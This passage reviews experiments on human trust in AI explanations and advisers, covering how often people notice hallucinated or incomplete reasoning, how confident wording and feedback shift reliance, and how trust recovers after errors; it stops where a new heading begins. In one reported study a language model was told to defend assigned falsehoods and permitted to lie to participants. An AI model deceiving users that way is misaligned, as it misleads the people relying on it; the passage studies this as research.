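The experiment combined two verdicts with four kinds of explanation, making eight conditions with about 100 people in each. The researchers recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants answered three questions in a fixed order. They first answered yes or no to "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" They then rated their agreement with the verdict from 1 to 7. Finally, they answered "Would you trust this system to make similar judgments without human review?", also on a seven-point scale. The researchers did not tell them which verdict matched the label.

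Each person saw only one explanation, so nobody could become suspicious after a run of absurd answers, as participants in the experiments by Nahar and colleagues might have. But this also means the experiment measured only first impressions of a system, not trust built up over weeks of use.

### Which errors people noticed

| Explanation | Said it contained an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 3.23 |
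| Omission | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Two thirds of the participants flagged the hallucinations, but only about two fifths flagged the omissions. The 15.5 percent in the first row is the rate of false suspicion, so some of the people who flagged a flawed explanation presumably did so without noticing a specific flaw.

Sensitivity, or d′, allows for this. The paper does not report it for the participants, but it follows from the table if each kind of error is a signal and the clean explanations are the noise:

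Hallucinations: d′ = z(0.663) − z(0.155) = 0.42 + 1.02 ≈ 1.4

Omissions: d′ = z(0.394) − z(0.155) = −0.27 + 1.02 ≈ 0.75

The same calculation gives about 1.5 for contradictions. So people distinguished hallucinated explanations from clean ones about as well as Nahar's unwarned readers recognised major hallucinations (1.32). They recognised omissions about as poorly as those readers recognised minor hallucinations (0.70). The tasks were too different for these similarities to mean much.

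A reader can check for an invented object by looking at the picture, but to notice an omission they have to work out what the argument needed. It is also unclear whether every omission was an error, because Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have considered some missing steps too obvious to mention. If so, "no" was sometimes a reasonable answer, and the d′ for omissions understates how well people noticed the gaps that mattered.

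Omissions are also common in explanations that models write without interference. Park and colleagues examined six models from 2024 and earlier and found omissions in 36 to 42 percent of the commercial models' explanations. In a later check of 50 explanations from GPT-5.2, the rate for all three errors together was 23 percent. Another model labelled the explanations in both cases, so these figures are rough.

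### Trust after a noticed and an unnoticed error

About 600 people read a flawed explanation. Those who said it contained an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who did not rated it at 3.12. Explanations without errors received 3.23. Average trust was therefore 1.24 points lower when people noticed an error but only 0.11 points lower when they did not, as one would expect from the seen error rate.

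With about 350 people in one group and 250 in the other, a gap of 1.13 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to tell whether noticing the hallucination caused the gap, because the verdict also had a large effect on both answers.

| Explanation | Flagged, verdict matches label | Flagged, opposite verdict | Trust, verdict matches label | Trust, opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
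| Clean | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

(The paper's combined detection rates differ from the averages of these figures by up to two percentage points.)

People trusted a system that gave the majority's verdict for a partly invented reason (3.02) more than one that gave the opposite verdict with flawless reasoning (1.97). Across all participants, trust correlated more strongly with agreement (0.82) than with noticing an error (−0.45). Park and colleagues conclude that people's trust mostly reflects whether they accept the verdict.

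The verdict also changed how readily people reported errors. For hallucinations, d′ was 1.78 when the verdict matched the label and 1.39 when it did not, a fairly small difference. The threshold c fell much further, from 0.86 to −0.08. People needed much stronger evidence to fault an explanation when its conclusion was one most people share than when the conclusion seemed wrong to them.

So the people who flagged an error had more often read an unpopular verdict, which would have lowered their trust anyway. They had also read more hallucinations and contradictions and fewer omissions. The paper does not estimate how much this matters, but the figures in the table allow an estimate. If noticing had no effect and everyone in a condition gave that condition's average trust rating, the people who flagged an error would still have averaged 2.24, and the others 2.77. That accounts for 0.53 of the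 1.13-point gap in trust.

If noticing is instead associated with the same drop in trust within every condition, a drop of about 0.7 points reproduces both reported averages, 1.99 and 3.12. This is a better estimate of the difference in trust between someone who noticed the error and someone who read the same kind of explanation but didn't notice it.

The average trust of 3.12 among people who missed an error is also close to the clean average of 3.23 partly by coincidence. About 64 percent of them had seen the verdict that matched the label, compared with half of those who read a clean explanation. If 64 percent of the clean readers had seen that verdict, their average would be about 3.55, so people who reported no error still trusted the flawed explanations about 0.4 points less. Some may have sensed a problem but not been confident enough to report it. Others may have found an argument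 with a missing step less persuasive without considering it an error.

Unnoticed errors therefore seem to cost some trust, though probably less than noticed ones.

### Who notices?

Park and colleagues could randomly assign which explanation people saw, but not who noticed its error. People who already distrust AI may look harder for errors, and would give low trust ratings whether or not they found any. Ding and colleagues faced the same problem with readers who checked citations, and considered it more likely that low trust led readers to check than that checking lowered their trust.

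There is good evidence that distrustful people flag more output as wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical half of this group rejected more of both the wrong and the right figures. Because the survey came first, errors in the task cannot have caused these attitudes.

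The order of the questions may also have widened the gap. Someone who has just said that an explanation contains an error may feel inconsistent if they then give the system a high trust rating. A stronger test would point out the error to a random half of the readers and compare their ratings with the other half's.

Reports from people who used a chatbot for a practical job suggest the same thing, but less consistently. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants asked a chatbot for help with computer security settings. In the pilot study, those who noticed that its directions through the Windows menus were wrong became less inclined to trust it in general. In the full study, some participants had built up enough trust to excuse bad advice, while others judged each task separately, so their trust depended on the latest answer. Some participants doubted the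 advice but followed it anyway.

The trust ratings in the moral-judgement experiment come from one question. The paper's main text gives its wording as trust in the system without human review, but the appendix describes it as trust in the response overall. The difference affects how to read the ratings, because a person can reject one answer and still think well of the system that produced it. Trust without human review is also a demanding standard, and even clean explanations with the popular verdict averaged only 4.45 out of 7. Many people would probably refuse to let any machine make moral judgements unsupervised, however good its reasoning.

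### How much does noticing explain?

Hallucinations lowered trust more than omissions did, by 2.86 − 2.22 = 0.64 points. People also noticed them more often. A simple mixture shows how much of the first difference the second could produce. Suppose that everyone who notices an error gives a trust rating of 1.99 and everyone who misses one gives 3.12, whatever the error is. If D is the detection rate, average trust is then

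predicted trust = D × 1.99 + (1 − D) × 3.12

This calculation is not in the paper either. It gives the following results.

| Error | Detection rate | Predicted trust | Observed trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 2.67 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.34 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 2.37 | 2.22 |

The predicted gap between omissions and hallucinations is about 0.30 points, so noticing would account for roughly half of the 0.64 points that Park and colleagues observed. That share is probably too high, because the 1.13-point difference behind the prediction includes the effects of the verdict and the type of error. With the smaller difference of 0.7, the predicted gap is 0.19, a little under a third of the observed gap.

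Part of the remainder may reflect how serious the errors seemed. Even a reader who notices a missing step can take it for brevity. An object that is not in the picture is harder to excuse and gives the reader more reason to expect other invented details. The yes-or-no question also measured noticing crudely, since people with a strong suspicion and people with none might both have answered no.

Park and colleagues also count the people who missed an error and still rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher. With the majority's verdict, they report 42 percent for omissions and only 9 percent for hallucinations. The 9 percent is difficult to reconcile with their other results. About 49 percent of people in that condition missed the hallucination, and average agreement was 4.68. If only 9 percent both missed it and gave a high rating, the people who noticed the error would have to have agreed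 with the verdict more than those who missed it, which contradicts the correlations in the paper. The detection rates and average ratings are a safer basis for comparing the errors.

### Confident wording

The experiment also varied how certain the explanations sounded. GPT-4 inserted words such as "definitely" and "obvious" into one version and words such as "might" and "perhaps" into another. A neutral version used moderate terms such as "likely". The content, including any error, otherwise stayed the same.

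| Tone | Flagged, verdict matches label | Flagged, opposite verdict | Trust, verdict matches label | Trust, opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38.3% | 62.3% | 3.58 | 1.78 |
| Confident | 31.2% | 52.0% | 3.54 | 1.76 |
| Hedged | 36.4% | 61.5% | 3.60 | 1.67 |

Confident wording lowered the share of people who reported an error, by 7 percentage points with the majority's verdict and by 10 with the opposite verdict. The drop was largest for omissions. Hedging made little difference compared with the neutral version, perhaps because the "likely" in that version is already a mild hedge.

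It's unclear whether the confident tone made errors harder to see or made people less willing to report them, but either would mean that users flag fewer errors. The paper describes these figures as averages over the three errors, but they match the averages over all four kinds of explanation, including those without errors. Some of the drop could therefore come from people suspecting fewer errors where there were none.

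Trust hardly changed, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that noticing errors lowers trust, because an experiment of this size could easily have missed the effect. Flagging fell by about 9 percentage points, which, multiplied by the full trust gap of 1.13, predicts a rise in trust of only 0.10 points. If the tones were split evenly, about 267 people saw each one. Assuming their ratings had a standard deviation of around 1.7, the standard error of the difference between two tones would be about 0.15, which is larger than the predicted rise.

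*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, found a similar pattern with politeness. The researchers gave 120 students a simulated chatbot to help with 30 difficult quiz questions. The chatbot gave plausible false answers to nine of the questions. One group received the answers in a neutral, encyclopaedic tone, and the other received versions with polite phrases such as "with respect".

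The neutral group chose the chatbot's false answer on 25 percent of all questions and the polite group on 20 percent. (The quiz scores add up only if these are shares of all questions.) The chatbot gave false answers to 30 percent of the questions, so students accepted about 83 percent of the hallucinations in the neutral group and about 67 percent in the polite group. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the chatbot.

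Pak and colleagues suggest that politeness made students pay closer attention, because the polite group reported more mental effort. The wording itself may also have helped. In their published example, the polite version of a false answer about an architect ends by saying that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which nearly invites readers to doubt the answer. This result and the one for confident wording both suggest that a change in wording can alter how many errors people catch without visibly changing their trust ratings, though neither establishes that tone has no effect on trust. A developer who monitored only trust ratings would probably overlook the change in how many errors people catch.

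### Moral judgements and other questions

The questions prompted people to look for errors, as in the experiments by Nahar and colleagues, so everyday readers would probably notice fewer. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people in cooperative conversation seldom assess whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study of unfaithful explanations, which do not reflect how the model reached its answer. When participants saw explanations in isolation, they rated answers with unfaithful ones as no less trustworthy than answers with genuine ones. Park's participants also saw one explanation each, but they trusted the flawed ones less. The prompt to look for errors is one possible reason, although an unfaithful explanation need not contain anything visibly false.

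Nahar's readers noticed only a quarter of the minor hallucinations. If unprompted readers noticed hallucinations at the same rate, and noticing lowers trust by 0.7 points, average trust would be about 0.3 points higher.

Moral questions also lack firm right answers. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) says the MORALISE situations cover 13 moral topics, each with only two possible labels. Park and colleagues treat the labels as a record of majority opinion and do not expect everyone to agree with them, so some of the "false suspicion" is debatable. Among people who read a clean explanation, 27 percent said it contained an error when it supported the unpopular verdict, compared with 4 percent when it supported the popular one. Many of those who reported an error in the explanation for the unpopular verdict may have meant that no sound argument could lead to that conclusion.

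Agreement would be a less useful guide for a drug dose or a court case, because many readers have no opinion of their own to compare with the answer, so they might notice fewer errors. But readers can check a fabricated dose or case and learn for certain that the system was wrong. The hallucinations in this experiment were unusually easy to check because they concerned an image on the same screen.

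### The same order as misses and false alarms

Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms harmed the Illinois students' work more than misses did. If we match hallucinations with false alarms and omissions with misses, the trust ratings follow the same order.

The moral-judgement experiment supports noticeability as an explanation more clearly than the Illinois one did, because people noticed the more harmful error more often. In the Illinois experiment, students caught the more harmful error less often. Contradictions provide a further test, because they have no close counterpart among alarm errors. People noticed them about as often as hallucinations and gave the system almost the same trust rating afterwards, 2.33 compared with 2.22, so invention itself does not seem to have lowered trust much further.

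The comparison is weakest for omissions. In the drone experiment by Jackson, Sato and colleagues, misses and false alarms lowered trust by similar amounts when they were equally noticeable. The mixture calculation suggests that hallucinations would still have lowered trust more than omissions if people had noticed both equally often. But a missed collision warning is a serious failure of the aid's only function, while each omission here removed one sentence from an explanation and left the verdict unchanged. A drone operator also sees the other aircraft approach after a missed warning, whereas nothing that happened after participants read an incomplete explanation could have revealed the missing step.

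## An assistant that was always wrong: trust with and without feedback

Park and colleagues could not randomly assign who noticed an error, so some of the distrust they measured may have existed before people noticed one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (November 2026) largely avoided this problem in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In four experiments, people talked to an adviser five times, and the researchers either showed them the correct answer after each conversation or withheld it. In the third experiment, the researchers chose at random who saw the answers.

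### Five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers had picked questions that people find hard. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when somebody drops a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it falls). In the first two experiments, students got 49 percent right on average, no better than guessing.

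Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The assistant was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, true or false, and gave it permission to lie. The students knew only that "the advisor" might not always be correct.

The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none. The four questions were ones the student had answered with great confidence, two correctly and two wrongly. In the fifth conversation the assistant always argued against the student's answer, and Jones and colleagues counted how many students switched to the assistant's side. Switching measures dependence, although the paper's title calls it trust. The researchers collected ratings of the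 assistant separately, at the end.

| Share persuaded in the last conversation | Right in all four | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

The last question in Experiments 1 and 2 was one on which the student had little confidence, so many would have switched anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance rate as

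chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

where c is the student's confidence in the original answer. A student with no confidence would switch half the time and a certain one never. The average in Experiment 1 was about 40 percent. The always-wrong assistant still persuaded 61 percent, even though the screen had just shown students that it was wrong four times in a row. On a two-choice question, an assistant known to be always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can pick the other answer. Most students did not treat it that way.

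Without feedback, an assistant that had argued for four false answers was as persuasive as one that had argued for four true ones.

The researchers ran Experiments 1 and 2 at different times, so the two groups of students might have differed. In Experiment 3, they removed that doubt by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback. They also made persuasion harder, because the last question was now the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

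With feedback, the always-right assistant was 46 points more persuasive than the always-wrong one. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant was 10 points more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 97 students held conversations without feedback, so the margin of error is roughly 20 points either way. Being right might therefore help a little without feedback, but clearly much less than with it.

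### Feedback on a good assistant

People seem to gain trust in an assistant, or at least to depend on it more, when someone confirms that it was right. Jones and colleagues conclude instead that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained, and the first two experiments fit this well. Feedback cut dependence on the always-wrong assistant from 89 to 61 percent and left dependence on the always-right one at about 90 percent, where it had little room to rise. Experiment 3 left more room for an increase, and feedback raised dependence on the always-right assistant from 38 to 67 percent, about as much as it lowered dependence on the always-wrong one.

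Students also learned from the feedback whether their own judgments were right. Those who disagreed with the always-right assistant found out each time that they had been confident and wrong, while those who disagreed with the always-wrong one found out that they had been right. Some of the change in dependence on the assistant may therefore reflect changes in self-confidence, which the experiment did not separate from opinions of the assistant.

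After seeing the assistant proved right four times, 67 percent of these students gave up a correct answer when it was wrong the fifth time. This result deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because an ordinary chatbot user is more likely to be in this position than to have an assistant that is never right. Feedback protected students from an assistant that was always wrong, but it also made them more vulnerable to the first error of one that had been right until then.

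### Hints and human advisers

Half of the students in Experiment 3 saw a single line from "The LLM Assistant" recommending an answer, instead of a conversation. With feedback, 25 percent followed a hint after four correct ones and 6 percent after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 percent.

The hints were much less persuasive than the conversations, but feedback had a similar effect on both. Jones and colleagues suggest that students learned how often the source was right, as they might with any cue, and that rapport from conversation added little. If so, people learn about a chatbot much as they learn about an alarm. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, since a good record moved students' confidence about twice as far in conversations as with hints, a difference that was just statistically significant.

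Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 decision-makers, recruited online, each talked either to the model or to another participant who had received the same instructions to persuade. All of them got feedback, and in the first four of the five conversations their adviser was right either every time or twice. Across all five, people ended up agreeing with the model 83 percent of the time and with the human 65 percent.

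| Last conversation | Right in all four | Right in two |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded by GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Persuaded by a human | 51% | 45% |
| Would follow GPT-5's advice in real life (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Would follow the human's advice in real life (1–7) | 4.3 | 3.8 |

A perfect record helped the model a great deal but hardly helped the humans. People gave the humans less credit even though they had noticed the humans' record, since they rated advisers with perfect records, human or not, as wrong less often.

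The quality of the arguments may explain this better than attitudes to machines, since an adviser whose reasons sound wrong gains little trust from being proved right. The researchers had not told participants whether the adviser was a person, and those who talked to a human guessed "AI" about half the time. Even when human advisers were assigned the true answer, 35 percent of their conversations contained a false statement, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, compared with 5 percent of the model's.

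### Suspected and confirmed errors

In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, students without feedback noticed some of the assistant's errors. When an assistant contradicted a student, the always-right one persuaded the student 83 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 53 percent. Students therefore rejected nearly half of the false claims that went against their own answers. In the fifth conversation, however, they followed the two assistants equally often.

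Hearing the assistant defend a false claim seems to have helped some students recognize that it was wrong, which they apparently couldn't tell from the answer alone. In Experiment 3, after a conversation with the assistant, students without feedback accepted 81 percent of the true claims that contradicted them and 48 percent of the false ones. With hints that gave only an answer, they accepted 25 percent of the true answers and 32 percent of the false ones.

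They also had to know something about the question. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a language model arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 1 percentage point with people who were 50 percent confident in their own answer, and about 17 points with people who were 90 percent confident. Most people ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, so they will usually be closer to the less confident group.

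How often students resisted the assistant's claims gives a rough estimate of the error rate they perceived, though resisting a claim is not quite the same as noticing an error. The always-wrong assistant contradicted each student twice and agreed with the student's mistakes twice. Students had little reason to doubt it when it agreed. If they rejected 47 percent of the contradictions and none of the agreements, they suspected an error in about 24 percent of its answers, although all of them were wrong. That is below the 30 percent error rate that people tolerate in an aid, according to the rule of thumb from Drnec and colleagues.

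The same calculation gives about 8 percent for the always-right assistant, so the two groups should still have behaved somewhat differently. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Bayes' theorem shows why this can be reasonable. Take a user who is 90 percent sure that an assistant is good, meaning right 90 percent of the time, and otherwise expects it to be right half the time. A confirmed error multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.1/0.5. If the assistant merely disagrees with the user, who has a probability c of being right, the multiplier is

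[0.1·c + 0.9·(1 − c)] / 0.5

because a good assistant will also disagree whenever the user is wrong and it is right.

| What happens | Multiplier | User's belief that the assistant is good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 90% |
| Confirmed error | 0.20 | 64% |
| Disagreement, user 90% sure | 0.36 | 76% |
| Disagreement, user 60% sure | 0.84 | 88% |

These figures are invented, but the order does not depend on them. A suspected error is weaker evidence than a confirmed one, and very weak for someone who is unsure of the subject. Users also think better of the assistant when it agrees with them, even when both are wrong.

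The ratings leave it uncertain how far people without feedback consciously registered the errors. At the end of Experiment 2, students without feedback rated how often the assistant had been wrong, from 1 for rarely to 7 for very often. They gave 3.0 to the always-right assistant and 4.0 to both the one that was wrong half the time and the one that was always wrong. Students with feedback in Experiment 1 did distinguish between the last two, and their ratings were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6. In Experiment 3, which was larger, students without feedback did not rate the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often, but they did find it less persuasive and more likely to be deceiving them on purpose.

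Another result from Experiment 3 hints at some learning. In the first conversation without feedback, true and false claims were about equally persuasive (65 and 59 percent). The gap widened over the next three conversations, as it would if students were slowly forming a view of the assistant, but there was no sign of such a view in the fifth.

Even confirmed errors affected ratings more than behaviour. In Experiment 1, 61 percent of students followed the always-wrong assistant's advice. Minutes later, the students rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7.

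### How people judge advisers without feedback

Jones and colleagues had expected students to learn something about the assistant without feedback, because people in earlier studies had learned about advisers that way. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that advisers acquire a reputation quickly and lose a good one more easily than they gain it. According to Jones and colleagues, participants in that study estimated the years of historical events and could tell good advisers from bad ones without seeing the correct answers. For example, people can tell that an adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is unreliable, whereas 1778 is close enough to remind them of what they half know.

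A two-choice question offers no such clues, since a wrong answer cannot be wildly wrong. What remains is whether the adviser agrees. If a person is right with probability a and an independent adviser with probability b, they agree with probability

agreement = a·b + (1 − a)·(1 − b)

The person and the adviser agree when both are right or both are wrong. As long as the person does better than chance, a more accurate adviser will agree with them more often.

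Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people use this. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, then heard advice from one of four recorded advisers. Two advisers were right 80 percent of the time and two were right 60 percent of the time. The experimenters adjusted the task so that participants were right about 71 percent of the time. By the formula, participants should have agreed with the better advisers on about 63 percent of trials and with the worse ones on 54 percent. After up to 100 trials with each adviser, people who had received no trial-by-trial feedback let the better advisers influence them more. They also rated the better advisers as more trustworthy, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

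Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy when an adviser shares the person's mistakes. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy, so that some advisers agreed often without being accurate. Without feedback, trust ratings depended on agreement and not on accuracy. With feedback, they depended mostly on accuracy, although people still gave some extra trust to advisers who agreed with them. The researchers think people also give agreement more weight when they themselves feel confident. People who judge a chatbot by agreement would trust one that tends to tell them what they already think.

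The clue also weakens quickly with less practice or knowledge. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, let people choose between two advisers after trying both. In the dots task, with 60 trials per adviser and no feedback, people chose the more accurate one 57 percent of the time. In a task about historical dates, they had 15 trials per adviser, and their own answers were right only 59 percent of the time. Without feedback, they chose the more accurate adviser 45 percent of the time, not measurably different from chance. With feedback, they chose it 67 percent of the time.

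In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, agreement carried no information. They had deliberately selected questions so that each student was right about exactly half, and if a is one half, the formula gives one half whatever the value of b. The always-right and always-wrong assistants each agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice. Jones and colleagues offer this balance as one reason their students learned less than people in earlier studies. They also suspect that a fluent assistant can explain away an implausible answer, which an adviser limited to a number or a single word cannot do.

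This makes the design harsh but not unrealistic, since someone who asks a chatbot a yes-or-no question on an unfamiliar subject also has an *a* of about one half.

### Feedback when errors are less frequent

People can easily recognise an assistant that is always wrong once they see the correct answers, but a mediocre one is harder to spot. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort faulty products from intact ones by the length of bars on a screen. Without an aid, the students' sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8. Half of them then got an aid with a d′ of 2.6, whose advice was right 90 percent of the time, and half got one with a d′ of 1.05, whose advice was right 70 percent of the time. Within each group, half the students learned after every decision whether they had been right, as is usual in alarm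 research.

| Students' d′ with the aid | Feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Better aid | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Poorer aid | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Feedback helped students use the better aid, but it did not stop them using the poorer one, which made them less accurate than they had been alone. It had no measurable effect on trust ratings. All the students had already received feedback during 80 practice trials with their aid, so the comparison understates what feedback can teach. Still, those with the poorer aid had plenty of chances to find out that they were better off without it. Wiczorek and Meyer think these students may have treated the aid as a teammate whose advice they ought to take at least sometimes.

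Ordinary hallucinations are even rarer. If an assistant fabricates in 10 percent of its answers, about 66 percent of users (0.9⁴) would see no fabrications in their first four answers, even if somebody checked every answer for them. In Experiment 3, students were most likely to give up a correct answer after seeing a perfect record like this.

Other features of the experiments limit how far the results apply to everyday use. The results without feedback come entirely from psychology students at one American university, because everyone in the online sample got feedback. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and all five conversations took place in one session. People with more at stake or months of experience might judge an assistant more accurately.

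GPT-4.5 was also instructed to defend its false answers. A model that hallucinates has no such instruction and might back down when a user objects. The instructed models conceded in only 8 percent of the conversations in which they argued for a falsehood. On the other hand, some of the assigned falsehoods were hard to defend, and a model's own mistakes may be more plausible. In one case, the model had to argue that a jar was half full on day 5, when the sourdough starter in it doubled every day and filled it on day 10. It conceded more than half the time.

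The feedback was also unusual because it was either immediate and beyond doubt or absent. A chatbot user is more likely to get a colleague's objection, a search result that seems to contradict the answer, or a correction that arrives after they have used the answer. Jones and colleagues did not test how authoritative such a source would have to be before people treated the error as confirmed.

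## Early and late errors: how trust falls and recovers after a noticed mistake

People more often notice a single error among many good answers than use an assistant that is wrong every time, as some students did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) tested the single-error case in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, they showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 general trivia questions. Only the third answer was wrong. After each answer, participants rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model.

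### One wrong answer in twenty

Trust dropped immediately after the error and then recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings, probably in part because the two questions were about different things. For reliability, participants rated the answer on the screen, which contained no errors from the fourth answer on, while for trust they rated the model, which had still made a mistake.

Trust recovered along a logarithmic curve, which is steep at first and then flattens out:

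trust = a + b · ln(n)

Each doubling of the number of correct answers since the error adds the same amount of trust. The model gave 17 correct answers after its error, so half of the recovery over those 17 answers would come by the fourth.

Trust would recover in a similar way in a person who simply tracked the model's share of correct answers. With one error, that share is 67 percent after three answers, 90 percent after ten and 95 percent after 20. Slow recovery alone therefore does not show that people overreacted. Participants' comments are better evidence of overreaction, because they expressed lasting distrust even though every later answer was right.

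Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust "irrevocably". Their experiment gives little support for this, since trust followed a logarithmic curve, which keeps rising. They also placed the error at the same point for every participant, so they could not compare early errors with late ones.

Even a temporary loss of trust can make people's predictions worse if the system is good. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) describes prediction tasks in which people saw how each case had turned out. Their trust generally grew as they watched the system perform well. But when they followed advice that proved worse than their own judgement, they trusted the system less in the next task. Their own predictions then got worse, because they were backing away from a system that was, on average, better than they were.

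In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confident but wrong answers lowered people's trust over many later interactions. Some of this loss was limited to the type of question on which the system had been overconfident. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing legal cases may likewise stop asking it about law but keep using it for recipes.

### Attempts to repair trust

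Each participant in the trivia experiment also received one of three remedies: scores showing the model's confidence, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. Trust recovered equally well with all three.

The remedies may still have helped. Everyone received one, so the study could not measure how trust recovers without help. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 23 people, too few to detect a modest difference.

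*When Robots Say No* (2025) did include a comparison group. Its 38 participants rated their trust nine times while interacting with a robot, which did something to break that trust just before the fifth rating. Ratings fell in both groups and then began to rise, but by the ninth they were higher in the group that had received an explanation from the robot (p = 0.026). The kind of failure may matter. The title suggests that the robot refused to do something, and a refusal can have a good reason, whereas explaining a system's capabilities does not make a wrong trivia answer correct.

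Apologies seem to improve people's feelings more than their judgement of the machine. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot apologised after a scripted failure. Participants felt better about the interaction, but the apology only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability and abilities.

Trust can also recover with no obvious help from an explanation. A peer reviewer of *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) noted that, in the submitted draft, trust seemed to return fully to its starting level by the third round in every condition. The reviewer found this surprising because earlier research had usually found incomplete repair.

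Trust sometimes recovers while the errors continue. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) measured trust in a robot that helped people bathe. Participants' ratings of its reliability and technical competence fell when it started making mistakes, then rose almost to their original level even though the mistakes continued. The researchers could not explain this, but suggested people may have considered the mistakes minor. Participants may also have got used to them. If so, some of the recovery in the trivia experiment might have happened even without 17 correct answers in a row.

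### Early errors and the use of advice

*When Algorithms Err* (2023) used two experiments to test how the timing of an error affects people's use of a predictive algorithm. When the algorithm made a substantial error soon after people began using it, they used it much less, and the effect persisted. An error after extended use had a smaller effect, which soon wore off.

Timing no longer had a significant effect when people had more control over how they used the predictions. One possible reason is that an all-or-nothing choice magnifies a small loss of trust. After a single bad experience, someone who must either adopt or ignore a forecast may switch to ignoring it, while someone who can move part of the way towards it will perhaps just move a little less.

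In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) measured both trust and behaviour. Their 208 participants evaluated 14 legal cases, each before and after receiving advice from an algorithm. Rated trust fell after both early and late errors, then quickly recovered. Dependence on the advice fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

In both papers, an early error changes behaviour more than a late one, but the papers differ on how long the change lasts. Their findings on control are also hard to reconcile. Participants in the legal task could revise their first judgement after seeing the advice, which seems to give them a good deal of control, yet the timing of errors still affected what they did. Chatbot users have more control than participants in either study, since they can edit an answer, use one paragraph of it or ask again. It is unclear whether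 this protects them from overreacting to an early error.

Kahr and colleagues think that people build trust while a system performs well, and that this trust makes them more tolerant of an occasional error. An earlier experiment with a similar task, *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, supports the first half of this explanation. People estimated prison terms for 20 criminal cases, and their trust in an accurate model grew as they went along.

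Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, extends the work to longer periods. It includes a delivery-planning task in four sessions over two weeks and interviews with logistics staff who had used an AI planning tool for years. Familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, which the thesis says "may not always be appropriate". The students who had seen an assistant proved right four times and then gave up a correct answer on its advice illustrate the danger.

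First experiences seem to affect trust more than later ones, even when they are good. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found that a robot gained more trust from handling an object successfully when it did so earlier in the task. The paper attributes this to a primacy effect, a tendency to give more credit for early successes. The same pattern could arise if people averaged the robot's results, because each new result changes an average less than the one before.

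Teaching people about an AI system's flaws before they start to depend on it can backfire. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports an experiment with 234 people that asked participants to examine an AI system's performance critically. The exercise was meant to help them follow the system's advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Instead, it made them depend on the system less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses so early.

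### Late errors and trust ratings

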